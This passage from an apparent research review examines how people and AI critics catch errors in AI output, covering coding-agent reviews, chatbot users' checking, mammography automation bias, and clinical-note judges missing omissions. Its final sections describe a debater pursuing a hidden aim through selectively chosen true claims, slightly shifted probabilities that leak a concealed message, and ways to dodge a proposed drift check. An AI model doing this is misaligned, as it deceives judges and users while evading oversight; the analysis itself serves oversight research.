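These figures describe what reviewers happened to write, so Yang and colleagues also tested three coding agents with access to the full project. The agents raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns from human reviews. The people who wrote the files had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised, so the missed concerns were not mainly trivial. In one case, an agent praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure, although the file mentioned a folder that had never existed.

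Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the task, not to any particular model. Low effort may explain some of the low scores, because almost a third of the reviews by Codex, the lowest-scoring agent, were under 600 characters. A second person might also have missed many of the concerns. The gap between these scores and the 71.6% for inserted errors is too large to come from the models alone. An inserted error usually conflicts with something else in the paper, but a reviewer may need to know a project's history and purpose to see that a rule is unnecessary.

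### Pooling several critics

Using several models can catch some of the faults that a single model misses. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested with OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the inserted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best one. If the models had missed errors independently, they would together have found more than 99%, judging by their separate scores. They probably tended to miss the same errors, which would explain part of the shortfall. Some of the inserted errors may also not have been real errors, since the team checked 40 by hand and judged 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous.

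Pooling critics also pools their false alarms, which the experiment did not count. On a set of conference papers, the same six models together produced about 77 comments per paper before duplicates were removed, and somebody would have to check them. In the *Nature* study, a criticism from one AI reviewer made the same point as a criticism from another AI reviewer of the same paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weaker support for an objection than agreement among several people.

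Letting one critic report more may be cheaper. Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms per paper to fifteen, and also made some other changes to the reviewing tool. The model's average rose from 3.6 criticisms to 7.4, and its coverage of strong human criticisms rose from 27% to 42%. The share of its own criticisms that passed all three tests barely changed, from 94% to 95%. This suggests that the lower limit had kept out good criticisms as well as doubtful ones.

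But an AI grader decided which criticisms passed. On the same benchmark, it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had accepted 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The two sets of reviews may not be identical, but a gap of 29 points for one model and 3 for the other suggests that the grader is more lenient towards some critics than others. Until specialists have rated the longer reviews, the 95% is weak evidence that the extra objections are sound.

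## What human reviewers check, and the errors they miss when nothing is flagged

Most people who use an AI system's answer have no critic, opponent or audit plan to guide them, so they decide for themselves which claims, if any, to check. A critic's list changes what people look at, but they still have to decide whether to check anything not on it. The contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own.

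### What users question in conversation

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies. Users carried on without visible doubt in 71.3% of them, and asked for support (such as "What is your source?") or disputed the answer in the other 28.7%.

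The 28.7% figure leaves out people who checked a claim elsewhere without saying so. It includes many who only asked the assistant whether it was sure, which doesn't count as an audit because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. The records don't show which answers were right, so nobody can tell whether users questioned the incorrect ones. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those marking requests for support and 92% of those marking disputes, but nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model had missed.

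The answers gave users little to check claims against. About 32% appeared to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a written-out web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. Roughly a third of those apparent appeals were probably false matches, and removing them would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The released records may also be missing some links that users saw.

The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. Relative to carrying on, requests for support were about 10% more likely after answers that expressed uncertainty, and disputes were about 4% more likely. Topic, type of request and stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions slightly better than the answer's features did, but neither set of factors predicted them well.

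Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies and found that a small share contained much more questioning than the rest. In the top tenth, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of technical help conversations fell into this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. Code that doesn't run gives its user an obvious reason to object, while a false sentence in an essay may cause no trouble until somebody else reads it. The conversations with the most questioning may also have contained the most errors.

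### Links that people don't open

People may ignore sources even when an answer supplies them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots and judge their accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

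It is unclear whether these percentages count references or answers. ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about one source per answer. If they clicked in only 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate. The study was small and used the chatbots as they were in July 2025, but its participants, unlike most users, had been told to assess accuracy.

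### Showing where the model is uncertain

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing people the model's uncertainty could direct their checking. The 192 participants had degrees but no medical job. Each was asked eight difficult medical questions and, for each one, read an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

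A quarter of the participants saw plain answers. The others saw one of three displays:

- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, with a score for each
- shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of its choice of word.

Two of the displays led people to check wrong answers more than right ones. With the single score, the odds that people reported searching the web were 0.55 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones. With the diagram, the corresponding figures were 0.49 for opening a link and 0.43 for a web search. Plain answers and shaded words produced no significant difference of this kind, though the shading made people more likely to agree with the model.

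But the diagram also reduced checking overall. The odds that a participant opened a link were 0.42 times as high with the diagram as with plain answers. The percentages in the paper's text and table don't match, so the odds are a safer guide. If people with plain answers opened a link for 40% of answers, right or wrong, odds like these would mean that people with the diagram opened one for 16% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones. Their checking would be better targeted, but they would still check fewer of the wrong answers than people with plain answers.

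None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with plain answers. The differences were not significant. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's scores were often too confident and that the questions may have been too hard for checking to help. One participant reported carefully checking everything with web searches and still got half the questions wrong.

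### How much checking is worth the time

A person who skips a check isn't necessarily careless, since checking costs time and most claims may be true. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how long a sensible person would check an AI-written draft. Let q be the probability that the draft contains a fault, and κ the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

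1 − e^(−V/κ).

Repairing a fault costs R minutes if the checker finds it, and c minutes later on if nobody does. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. The best checking time is therefore

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

If the share of drafts with a fault before checking, q, is below a threshold q₀, the best choice is not to check at all. Above q₀, the checker does best to check just enough to bring the share of drafts that go out with a fault down to q₀, so a worse drafter gets more checking. As long as q stays above q₀, a better drafter saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable.

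Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which makes q₀ about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to a checker who knows the true error rate and to one who believes it is a tenth as high.

| Drafts with a fault | Minutes of checking, true rate known | Drafts released with a fault | Minutes of checking, rate believed ten times lower | Drafts released with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
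| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

In the first two rows, the trusting checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes on average once the later trouble is included. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes. A checker who isn't sure how good a system is should therefore risk overestimating its error rate rather than underestimating it.

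The model assumes that the checker takes into account all the time lost to a missed fault. Often other people lose most of that time. If the checker loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, q₀ rises to 10%, and it makes sense for the checker to pass a draft unread even when it has a 9% chance of being faulty. The formula also assumes that faults turn up at a steady rate during the search. When Lijo tried other patterns, the exact relation no longer held, but too much trust still never slowed the work or reduced errors.

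Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. By that count, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

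When told the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them in 96% of cases, switching between the two close to the break-even point. In the main test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked everything and missed no errors when it was told this rate. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs (9 of 40).

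In this part of the experiment, including a version with a warning, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error. All 16 errors it missed were in reviews where it never looked up such a line. It had been told a false error rate of 3%, and at that rate its instructions implied skipping the check. Checkers that reason well can still miss errors if they are misinformed about how often errors occur.

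One independent author ran the experiment on a single model, with the costs written into the model's instructions, so it provides no direct evidence about people. It also depends on planted errors. The AI system that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them.

### Flags that are wrong, ignored or missing

When a tool or colleague has already checked the material, a reviewer can make three main mistakes: accepting a false flag, dismissing a correct one, or missing an error that nobody flagged. Researchers can count all three in breast screening, because biopsies and later check-ups show which women had cancer.

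*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. A first reader, either an AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every case with these marks visible and could accept, remove or add marks. The table counts their decisions, one per breast.

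| What the first reader did | Decisions | Second reader's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a cancer | 316 | 13 cancers dismissed (4%) |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 cancers missed again (62%) |
| Marked a healthy breast | 394 | 201 false alarms accepted (51%) |
| Left a healthy breast unmarked | 998 | 55 false alarms added (6%) |

Of the 45 cancers that second readers missed, 32 had no correct mark from the first reader. The missing marks may not have caused those errors, because a cancer that one reader overlooks is usually harder to see, and the second reader might also have missed it when working independently. The study had no second readers who worked without marks, so it can't separate the effect of a missing mark from how hard the cancer was to see.

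The radiologists were more suspicious of marks from the AI system than of marks from colleagues. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI system, mainly because the radiologists rejected more of its false alarms. But the AI system had marked all 13 of the cancers that they dismissed after a correct mark. Their distrust, like that of the cautious judges in the debate experiments, helped them reject false flags but also led them to dismiss correct ones.

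Second readers were also less likely to reject a false flag that looked convincing. They rejected 63% of the AI system's false flags on large calcium deposits and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Most of the real cancers in the study appeared as masses.

### Cancers that the AI system did not mark

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with marks from a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked.

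For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a difference of four to five cancers. With AI, readers also fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI system was wrong.

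Of the cancers that the AI system failed to mark, readers missed 29% without AI and 61% with it, so only about half of the misses with AI can be attributed to the tool. An experiment without the unaided round could not have separated those misses from the ones readers would have made anyway.

By contrast, readers did better with AI on healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI but only two did with it. The system had given its marks on that case suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Low scores like these may have reassured readers about findings that already worried them.

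The order of the rounds might also explain both results. All the readers worked without AI first, and if they were less inclined to recall women in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Eye movements changed only when the AI system was wrong, which is some evidence against this explanation. Giving half the readers the AI marks in the first round would have settled the question. The AI system was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a screening tool should be. Readers who noticed that might have trusted it less than they would in daily work.

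A tool that makes people overlook unmarked cancers can still be useful overall. Suppose it marks 84 of 100 cancers, and readers find 71% of the 16 unmarked ones without the tool but only 39% with it. With the tool, they miss about five more of the unmarked cancers. They still find more cancers in total if the marks raise the detection rate for the other 84 by more than about 6 percentage points.

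An earlier experiment points to the same change in where people look. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists with and without an AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, with AI the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, and they spent more time on the suspicious areas. This is efficient if the system's marks are right, but it leaves less attention for anything the system has missed.

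After finding one abnormality in an image, people are more likely to overlook others, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. A correct flag can therefore lead a reviewer to miss a second problem in the same image. In an experiment modelled on reading medical images, *Satisfaction of search* linked these misses to stopping the search early. A reviewer who confirms one error on a critic's list may likewise feel that the review is complete.

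### Wrong scores for teaching videos

In most tests of reviewers, the material comes from people and the AI system comments on it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could notice errors in the comments themselves. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. Dong and colleagues had replaced 34 of the AI scores with false ones at least two points away on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of these as invalid tests, leaving 26.

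The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They caught unjustified praise 51% of the time and unjustified criticism 40% of the time.

At these rates, the judge can take little reassurance from an expert not disputing a score. If 10% of the scores were wrong, then by the earlier formula for unchallenged claims, a score that one of these experts didn't dispute would still have a 6.5% chance of being wrong.

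These conditions were favorable in some ways. The experts had already formed their own opinions, and they had been told that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that required specialist knowledge from outside the video to detect. Adding reviewers does little to catch such errors if they all lack the same knowledge. For example, one biology video contained a real error, placing DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system noticed this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they rated the video alone, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. If each expert had independently had a 44% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about once in a thousand times.

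The experts also seldom acted differently when they noticed a false score. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Roughly 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards a planted score. Because the experts had already rated the videos themselves, they may have been less likely to be misled, but also less likely to accept good advice.

On scores that nobody had altered, the experts' average distance from the reference rating fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI system's comments. However, the reference ratings were set by a researcher who had read those comments. When the reference comes from the experts' first ratings instead, the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. A second look might also have helped by itself, and there was no comparison group that rated the videos twice without AI.

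### Which experiments can blame the tool

The clearest comparison involving written work is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4, now an old model, handled badly. According to Lijo's summary, consultants working alone were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. Those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes.

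Because some consultants worked without AI, the extra errors can be attributed to having the model. The results don't show whether the consultants read a false claim and believed it or never examined it. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the model too much, or had too little at stake in the experiment to spend longer checking. He calculates that using GPT-4 on this problem was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

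In another mammogram study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 cases in 2024 without AI, with AI, and with AI that highlighted the areas behind its judgement. The table lists the comparisons that each experiment with people allows.

| Experiment | Comparison without AI | Can a missed error be blamed on the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | The same ten readers, six weeks earlier | Largely, but everyone worked without AI first |
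| *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* | The same six radiologists | Yes, for these readers and cases |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, business problem | A separate group | Yes for wrong final answers, but not for particular claims |
| Sossavi and colleagues, mammograms | None for the second readers | No, although AI and human first readers can be compared |
| Dong and colleagues, teaching videos | The same experts' first ratings | No, because nobody repeated the ratings without AI |
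| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical questions | None | No, although the displays can be compared with plain AI answers |

None of these experiments asked people to review code with and without an AI system's comments. Code would be a useful test because a reviewer can often run a program to see whether a suspected bug is real.

### What mammograms can tell us about text

Mammograms are good for measuring detection because the true answer is known, the reader's eyes can be tracked, and the same cases can be shown with and without marks. An AI system that marks suspicious areas resembles a critic that lists errors, so the experiments support the limited conclusion that a critic's list can make trained people less likely to find an error it omits.

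The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to text. In AuntMinnie's account, readers took a median of 25 to 34 seconds per case, and everything they needed was on the screen. Checking one claim in a research report may mean finding a paper, reading it and working out whether it supports the sentence. Radiologists who miss a cancer have usually at least glanced at the image, but someone who misses a false claim may never have opened its source. Ouyang and Narechania's students mostly didn't open the sources.

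Unlike a patch of tissue, a false sentence may also come with reasons to believe it, such as a plausible explanation and an appeal to experts. But written claims can contradict one another, so a careful reader can find errors without consulting other sources.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, concluded that readers' responses to AI marks vary even between types of medical image. The 32-point drop in Taib and colleagues' experiment may therefore not apply to a lawyer reading a contract.

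### Measured remedies

Experience only partly protects reviewers against AI errors. A study reported by Imaging Technology News (2023) had already found that wrong AI advice could impair mammogram readers at every level of expertise, and the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had a median of 14 years' practice.

Showing readers the reasons for an AI's mark has had one of the larger measured effects on how often it misleads them. In the study with six radiologists, wrong AI suggestions misled readers in 36.1% of the cases chosen to test this. When the system highlighted the areas it had based its judgement on, this fell to about 17%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, which appears to describe the same study, reports a fall from 41.7% to 20.0% among junior readers. But highlighting can only help with something the system has noticed. If it has missed a cancer, its explanation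 may direct attention to the wrong place.

Telling people that a judgement came from an AI system can help as well. Sossavi and colleagues revealed the first reader's identity in a random half of cases. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of those cases and in 13.6% of the others. These percentages seem to include cases with no error to correct, so they don't give the share of errors that readers caught. Of the 13 dismissed cancers, seven were in the half where readers knew the marks came from an AI system, and six were in the other half.

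The case for general warnings is weaker. Lijo told his AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs, compared with 22.5% without the warning, a difference of two briefs. He cites Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that removing misleading information restored AI code reviewers' ability to find faults, but warning them about it did not. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that it is better to keep reassuring, unverified statements away from the reviewer.

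Making checks faster should help even when reviewers know the true error rate. In Lijo's example, halving the average time needed to find a fault, from 5 minutes to 2.5, would also halve the share of faulty drafts that go out, to about 0.42%. For a draft with a 10% chance of a fault, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. These are predictions from a model, and nobody has yet tested them on people. They also assume that reviewers will use some of the time they save to check more thoroughly.

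A tool can also flag more. Taib and colleagues advise makers of AI systems to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They add that this shouldn't increase the number of marks, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. The two goals conflict unless the system becomes more accurate. But the radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study accepted half of the false marks they saw, so it isn't safe to rely on readers to discard them.

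Whichever remedy an organisation chooses, it needs to know what its own reviewers miss. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, because a software update can change the system's accuracy without anyone noticing. This test would show which cancers the system misses. To find out whether radiologists miss them too, the hospital would have to give them some of the test cases with the AI's marks and some without. The planted errors that give paid checkers a motive to look can also show what reviewers miss in written work, provided that some are in places no tool has flagged.

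## Missing facts and misleading selections of true claims

A reviewer can confirm that every sentence in an AI system's answer is true and still approve a misleading answer, because the answer may omit an important fact. Suppose a company in Rochester, New York, asks an AI system whether it can enforce a contract clause that bars a former employee from working for competitors. The system writes a memo containing 40 true claims about eight real cases, in each of which a court enforced a similar clause. The memo omits a ninth case, in which the appellate court whose rulings bind Rochester's trial courts refused to enforce a clause with the same wording, so the company will probably lose if it sues.

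No audit of the memo's claims can catch such an omission, however many claims the auditor checks. Suppose a memo has a 50% chance of being sound, and half of all unsound memos are unsound only because of an omission. If the memo passes a flawless check of every claim, its chance of being sound rises to only 67%, by the earlier formula for a passed audit.

The company wrongly assumes that no binding decision reaches the opposite conclusion, which the memo never states. If the system had written that, it would have made a false claim that anyone who knew the ninth case could have refuted.

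### What a careful reader can notice

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors present in an AI-drafted legal document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a missed controlling case. He argues that reviewing the document can't reveal omissions, even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. To find them, the lawyer has to redo the research. One New York judge has named "jurisdictional slippage", which includes ignoring controlling appellate decisions, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

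Court rules focus on errors that appear in a filing rather than on facts it leaves out. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires people to review AI-assisted filings carefully and ensure that they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. The Rochester memo meets the requirement on fabrication because all the cases and statutes it cites are real.

Williams probably goes too far in ruling out review altogether. If all eight cases came from other parts of the state, an experienced lawyer might ask why none came from the court that binds Rochester. But that question would come from the lawyer's knowledge of what such a memo should contain, not from checking the 40 claims.

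### Seven errors that no AI reviewer caught

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. AI systems found his first set too easily, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis needed, and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. He then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools.

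The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors.

In one of the seven cases, Litvak had deleted the paper's disclosures about preregistration (filing a study's plan in advance) and its statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this. But the edited paper looks just like an honest paper by researchers who never preregistered their study, so a reviewer couldn't have identified an error.

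Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions. If half were, seven errors picked at random would all be omissions about 0.6% of the time. If 70 were, that would happen 7.5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why all seven were omissions, unless most of the 100 errors were. But Litvak turned to deletions because the systems had caught his earlier errors, so his omissions may be harder to catch than typical ones. He also didn't check all 100 errors by hand or count false alarms.

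*AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found a similar weakness in an easier test. Models received both the original document and a copy with text deleted, but still did poorly at identifying what was missing. The test did not cover subtler gaps, such as missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

### AI judges of clinical notes

Developers of AI scribes, which write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, often use a second model to judge the notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions, which made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits of AI-written notes.

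The team made 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The team could not use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 it examined differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. It therefore listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of attempts failed its checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

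The judge had the transcript and scored each note separately. Fox and colleagues measured how often it scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In practice, a judge has one note and no complete copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the version that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones.

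The table shows how much each of five remedies changed the score for omissions.

| Remedy | Change in the score for omissions |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the note is complete as well as accurate | +0.04 to +0.08 |
| Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| Asking eight times and combining the answers | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions | +0.05 |
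| Letting an automated optimiser rewrite the instructions | −0.02 and +0.004 in two tests on new notes |

None of these made the judge usable on single notes. Asking about completeness, for example, led judges to flag more of the notes with missing facts, but also more of the complete ones. The explicit instruction worked better, raising detection from 13% to 26% without more false alarms, but the judge still wrongly flagged 12% of the complete notes.

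These judges had no room to reason before answering, which is a serious limitation given how much current models rely on reasoning. With room to reason, one judge's score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score for added and altered facts rose too, so the gap didn't close. When part of the test was repeated with a Gemini model, the same gap appeared, but one version caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, so the failure on single notes depends partly on the model.

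### Listing the facts before reading the note

A judge that looks only for false statements can't detect missing facts. When checking a note against a transcript, Fox and colleagues got better results by asking about individual facts than by asking "is anything missing?" One model listed about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removed weak entries and graded the rest by importance. The judge then checked whether each remaining fact was in the note, and the procedure flagged the note if any critical fact was absent.

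This procedure caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. It also named the missing fact, so a doctor could check the flag quickly. A single prompt that told a model to do the same listing and checking, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, and it cost about 5 cents per note instead of 45. Both methods missed most omissions and did worst when a fact had disappeared from its main place but survived elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the procedure caught none and the single prompt caught four. At the same settings on notes from commercial scribes, the procedure wrongly flagged 22% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, and the single prompt wrongly flagged 44%. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and the only doctor who checked the judges' verdicts was one of the authors, so independent tests would be valuable.

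Detection also depended on how the procedure combined its answers. An average over all the facts barely changes when one in 38 is missing. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Averaging would have the same problem with the Rochester memo, which covers eight of the nine relevant cases (89%) but omits the one that decides the matter.

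A checker could apply the method to the memo by listing the binding decisions before reading it. This would be harder than listing facts from a consultation, because the transcript contains everything the note should cover, whereas the checker would have to search the law for the decisions. If that search also missed the ninth case, the memo would pass the check despite omitting it.

### Physicians and planted omissions

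People may not have the same blind spot for omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

That is evidence against people being especially bad at catching omissions, but it also means the physicians missed most of the errors. It doesn't show that physicians are better than AI judges at finding omissions, because the tasks differed and the physicians didn't have the source document. Other published studies of human reviewers report detection rates as high as 92%, with the higher rates coming from easier tasks.

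Readers may see little reason to look for gaps in polished writing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions or inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

### Winning with true claims while pursuing a second aim

So far the omissions could all have been honest mistakes. A debater may also choose among true claims on purpose, and Holland and colleagues offer a framework for this. They distinguish a debater's *task objective*, which is to win, from a *latent objective*, which is any other effect it wants its messages to have. The debater maximises

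task objective + λ × latent objective,

where λ is the weight it gives to the second aim, while keeping its chance of winning above some acceptable level.

In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that somebody neglected its maintenance. The same could happen in Rochester if a debater argues, correctly, that the court won't enforce the clause. Twenty decisions would each prove this, and in ten of them the employer's lawyer had drafted the clause badly. If the debater cites only those ten, it wins with true statements but also leads the company to suspect its own lawyer, whose work wasn't part of the question.

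The proof itself covers only small biases in the probabilities that debater A states at each step of the doubly-efficient protocol. Debater B can dispute these probabilities, but B and the judge estimate them from samples, so they have to tolerate small differences. A can therefore safely shift each probability by any amount less than 1/(16d). In the easiest case, where d is 150, this limit is 1/2,400, so A can report about 50.04% instead of 50%.

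The shifts add up because the protocol draws each step's answer using the probability that A reports. Over 10,000 steps with a true probability of 50%, a shift of 1/2,400 adds about four yes answers, which disappear among chance variations of around 50. Over 5.76 million steps it adds 2,400, and chance variations are only around 1,200. A debater that shifts the probabilities up for one message and down for another has then made the two fairly easy to tell apart. More generally, for a shift of Δ over T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to

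Δ² × T

until the transcript gives away the whole message. Twice as many steps double it, and twice the shift quadruples it.

This result is theoretical, and Holland and colleagues ran no experiments with language models. They measure how much information a transcript contains about a hidden fact, not whether readers notice that information or come to believe something false. The shifts are also slight inaccuracies, whereas the debater in Rochester is perfectly accurate. In an example from the paper's appendix that is closer to the Rochester case, a program searches a list for any one of several correct answers and slightly favors one half of the list. Every answer it returns is correct, but its choice among them still conveys information.

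### A check for persistent drift, and its cost

Holland and colleagues suggest giving B a second ground for objecting. B could claim that A's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. The judge would then average the differences between A's figures and human judgements over those steps, and rule against A if the average was at least

1 / (4d × √W)

in either direction. Random errors tend to cancel in an average and a constant shift doesn't, so a longer window exposes smaller shifts. With this rule, an honest A defending a correct answer wins at least 60% of the time. An A that always shifts its figures by 1/(d × √W) or more wins less than 1% of the time.

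When d is 150, catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires a window of 256 steps, and catching a shift half that size requires 1,024. The debaters do no extra sampling at each step, so the judge does the extra work. If the judge took as many samples at every step in the window as the original protocol takes at a single disputed step, 256 steps would require about 5 billion human judgements.

A debater could still use a smaller shift and spread its message over more steps, or alternate the direction so that the shifts cancel within each window. The check also tests only accuracy, so the debater who cites ten true cases about careless drafting would pass it with an average difference of zero.

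### When an opponent can supply the missing fact

Supporters of debate can reply that an opponent would mention the ninth case. In a debate where both sides make free-form statements, this takes one sentence, and the judge can look up the decision. The opponent can also cross-examine an earlier copy of the first debater and ask whether any binding decision goes the other way. If the copy answers yes, the judge learns of the omission, and if it answers no, the opponent can refute that false claim.

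This works if the opponent knows about the ninth case, the case would change the verdict, and the rules allow new facts. The doubly-efficient protocol doesn't clearly allow new facts, because the opponent can only dispute whether a step is accurate. The case would come up under this protocol only if one of the steps were a search for contrary decisions.

If the court decided the ninth case last week, two copies of a model may both not know about it. A different opponent might know more, but even Litvak's whole group of systems together missed seven omissions. Those systems weren't competing for a reward, so an opponent trained to find omissions could do better. It would have to look beyond the first debater's account of the problem, which the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

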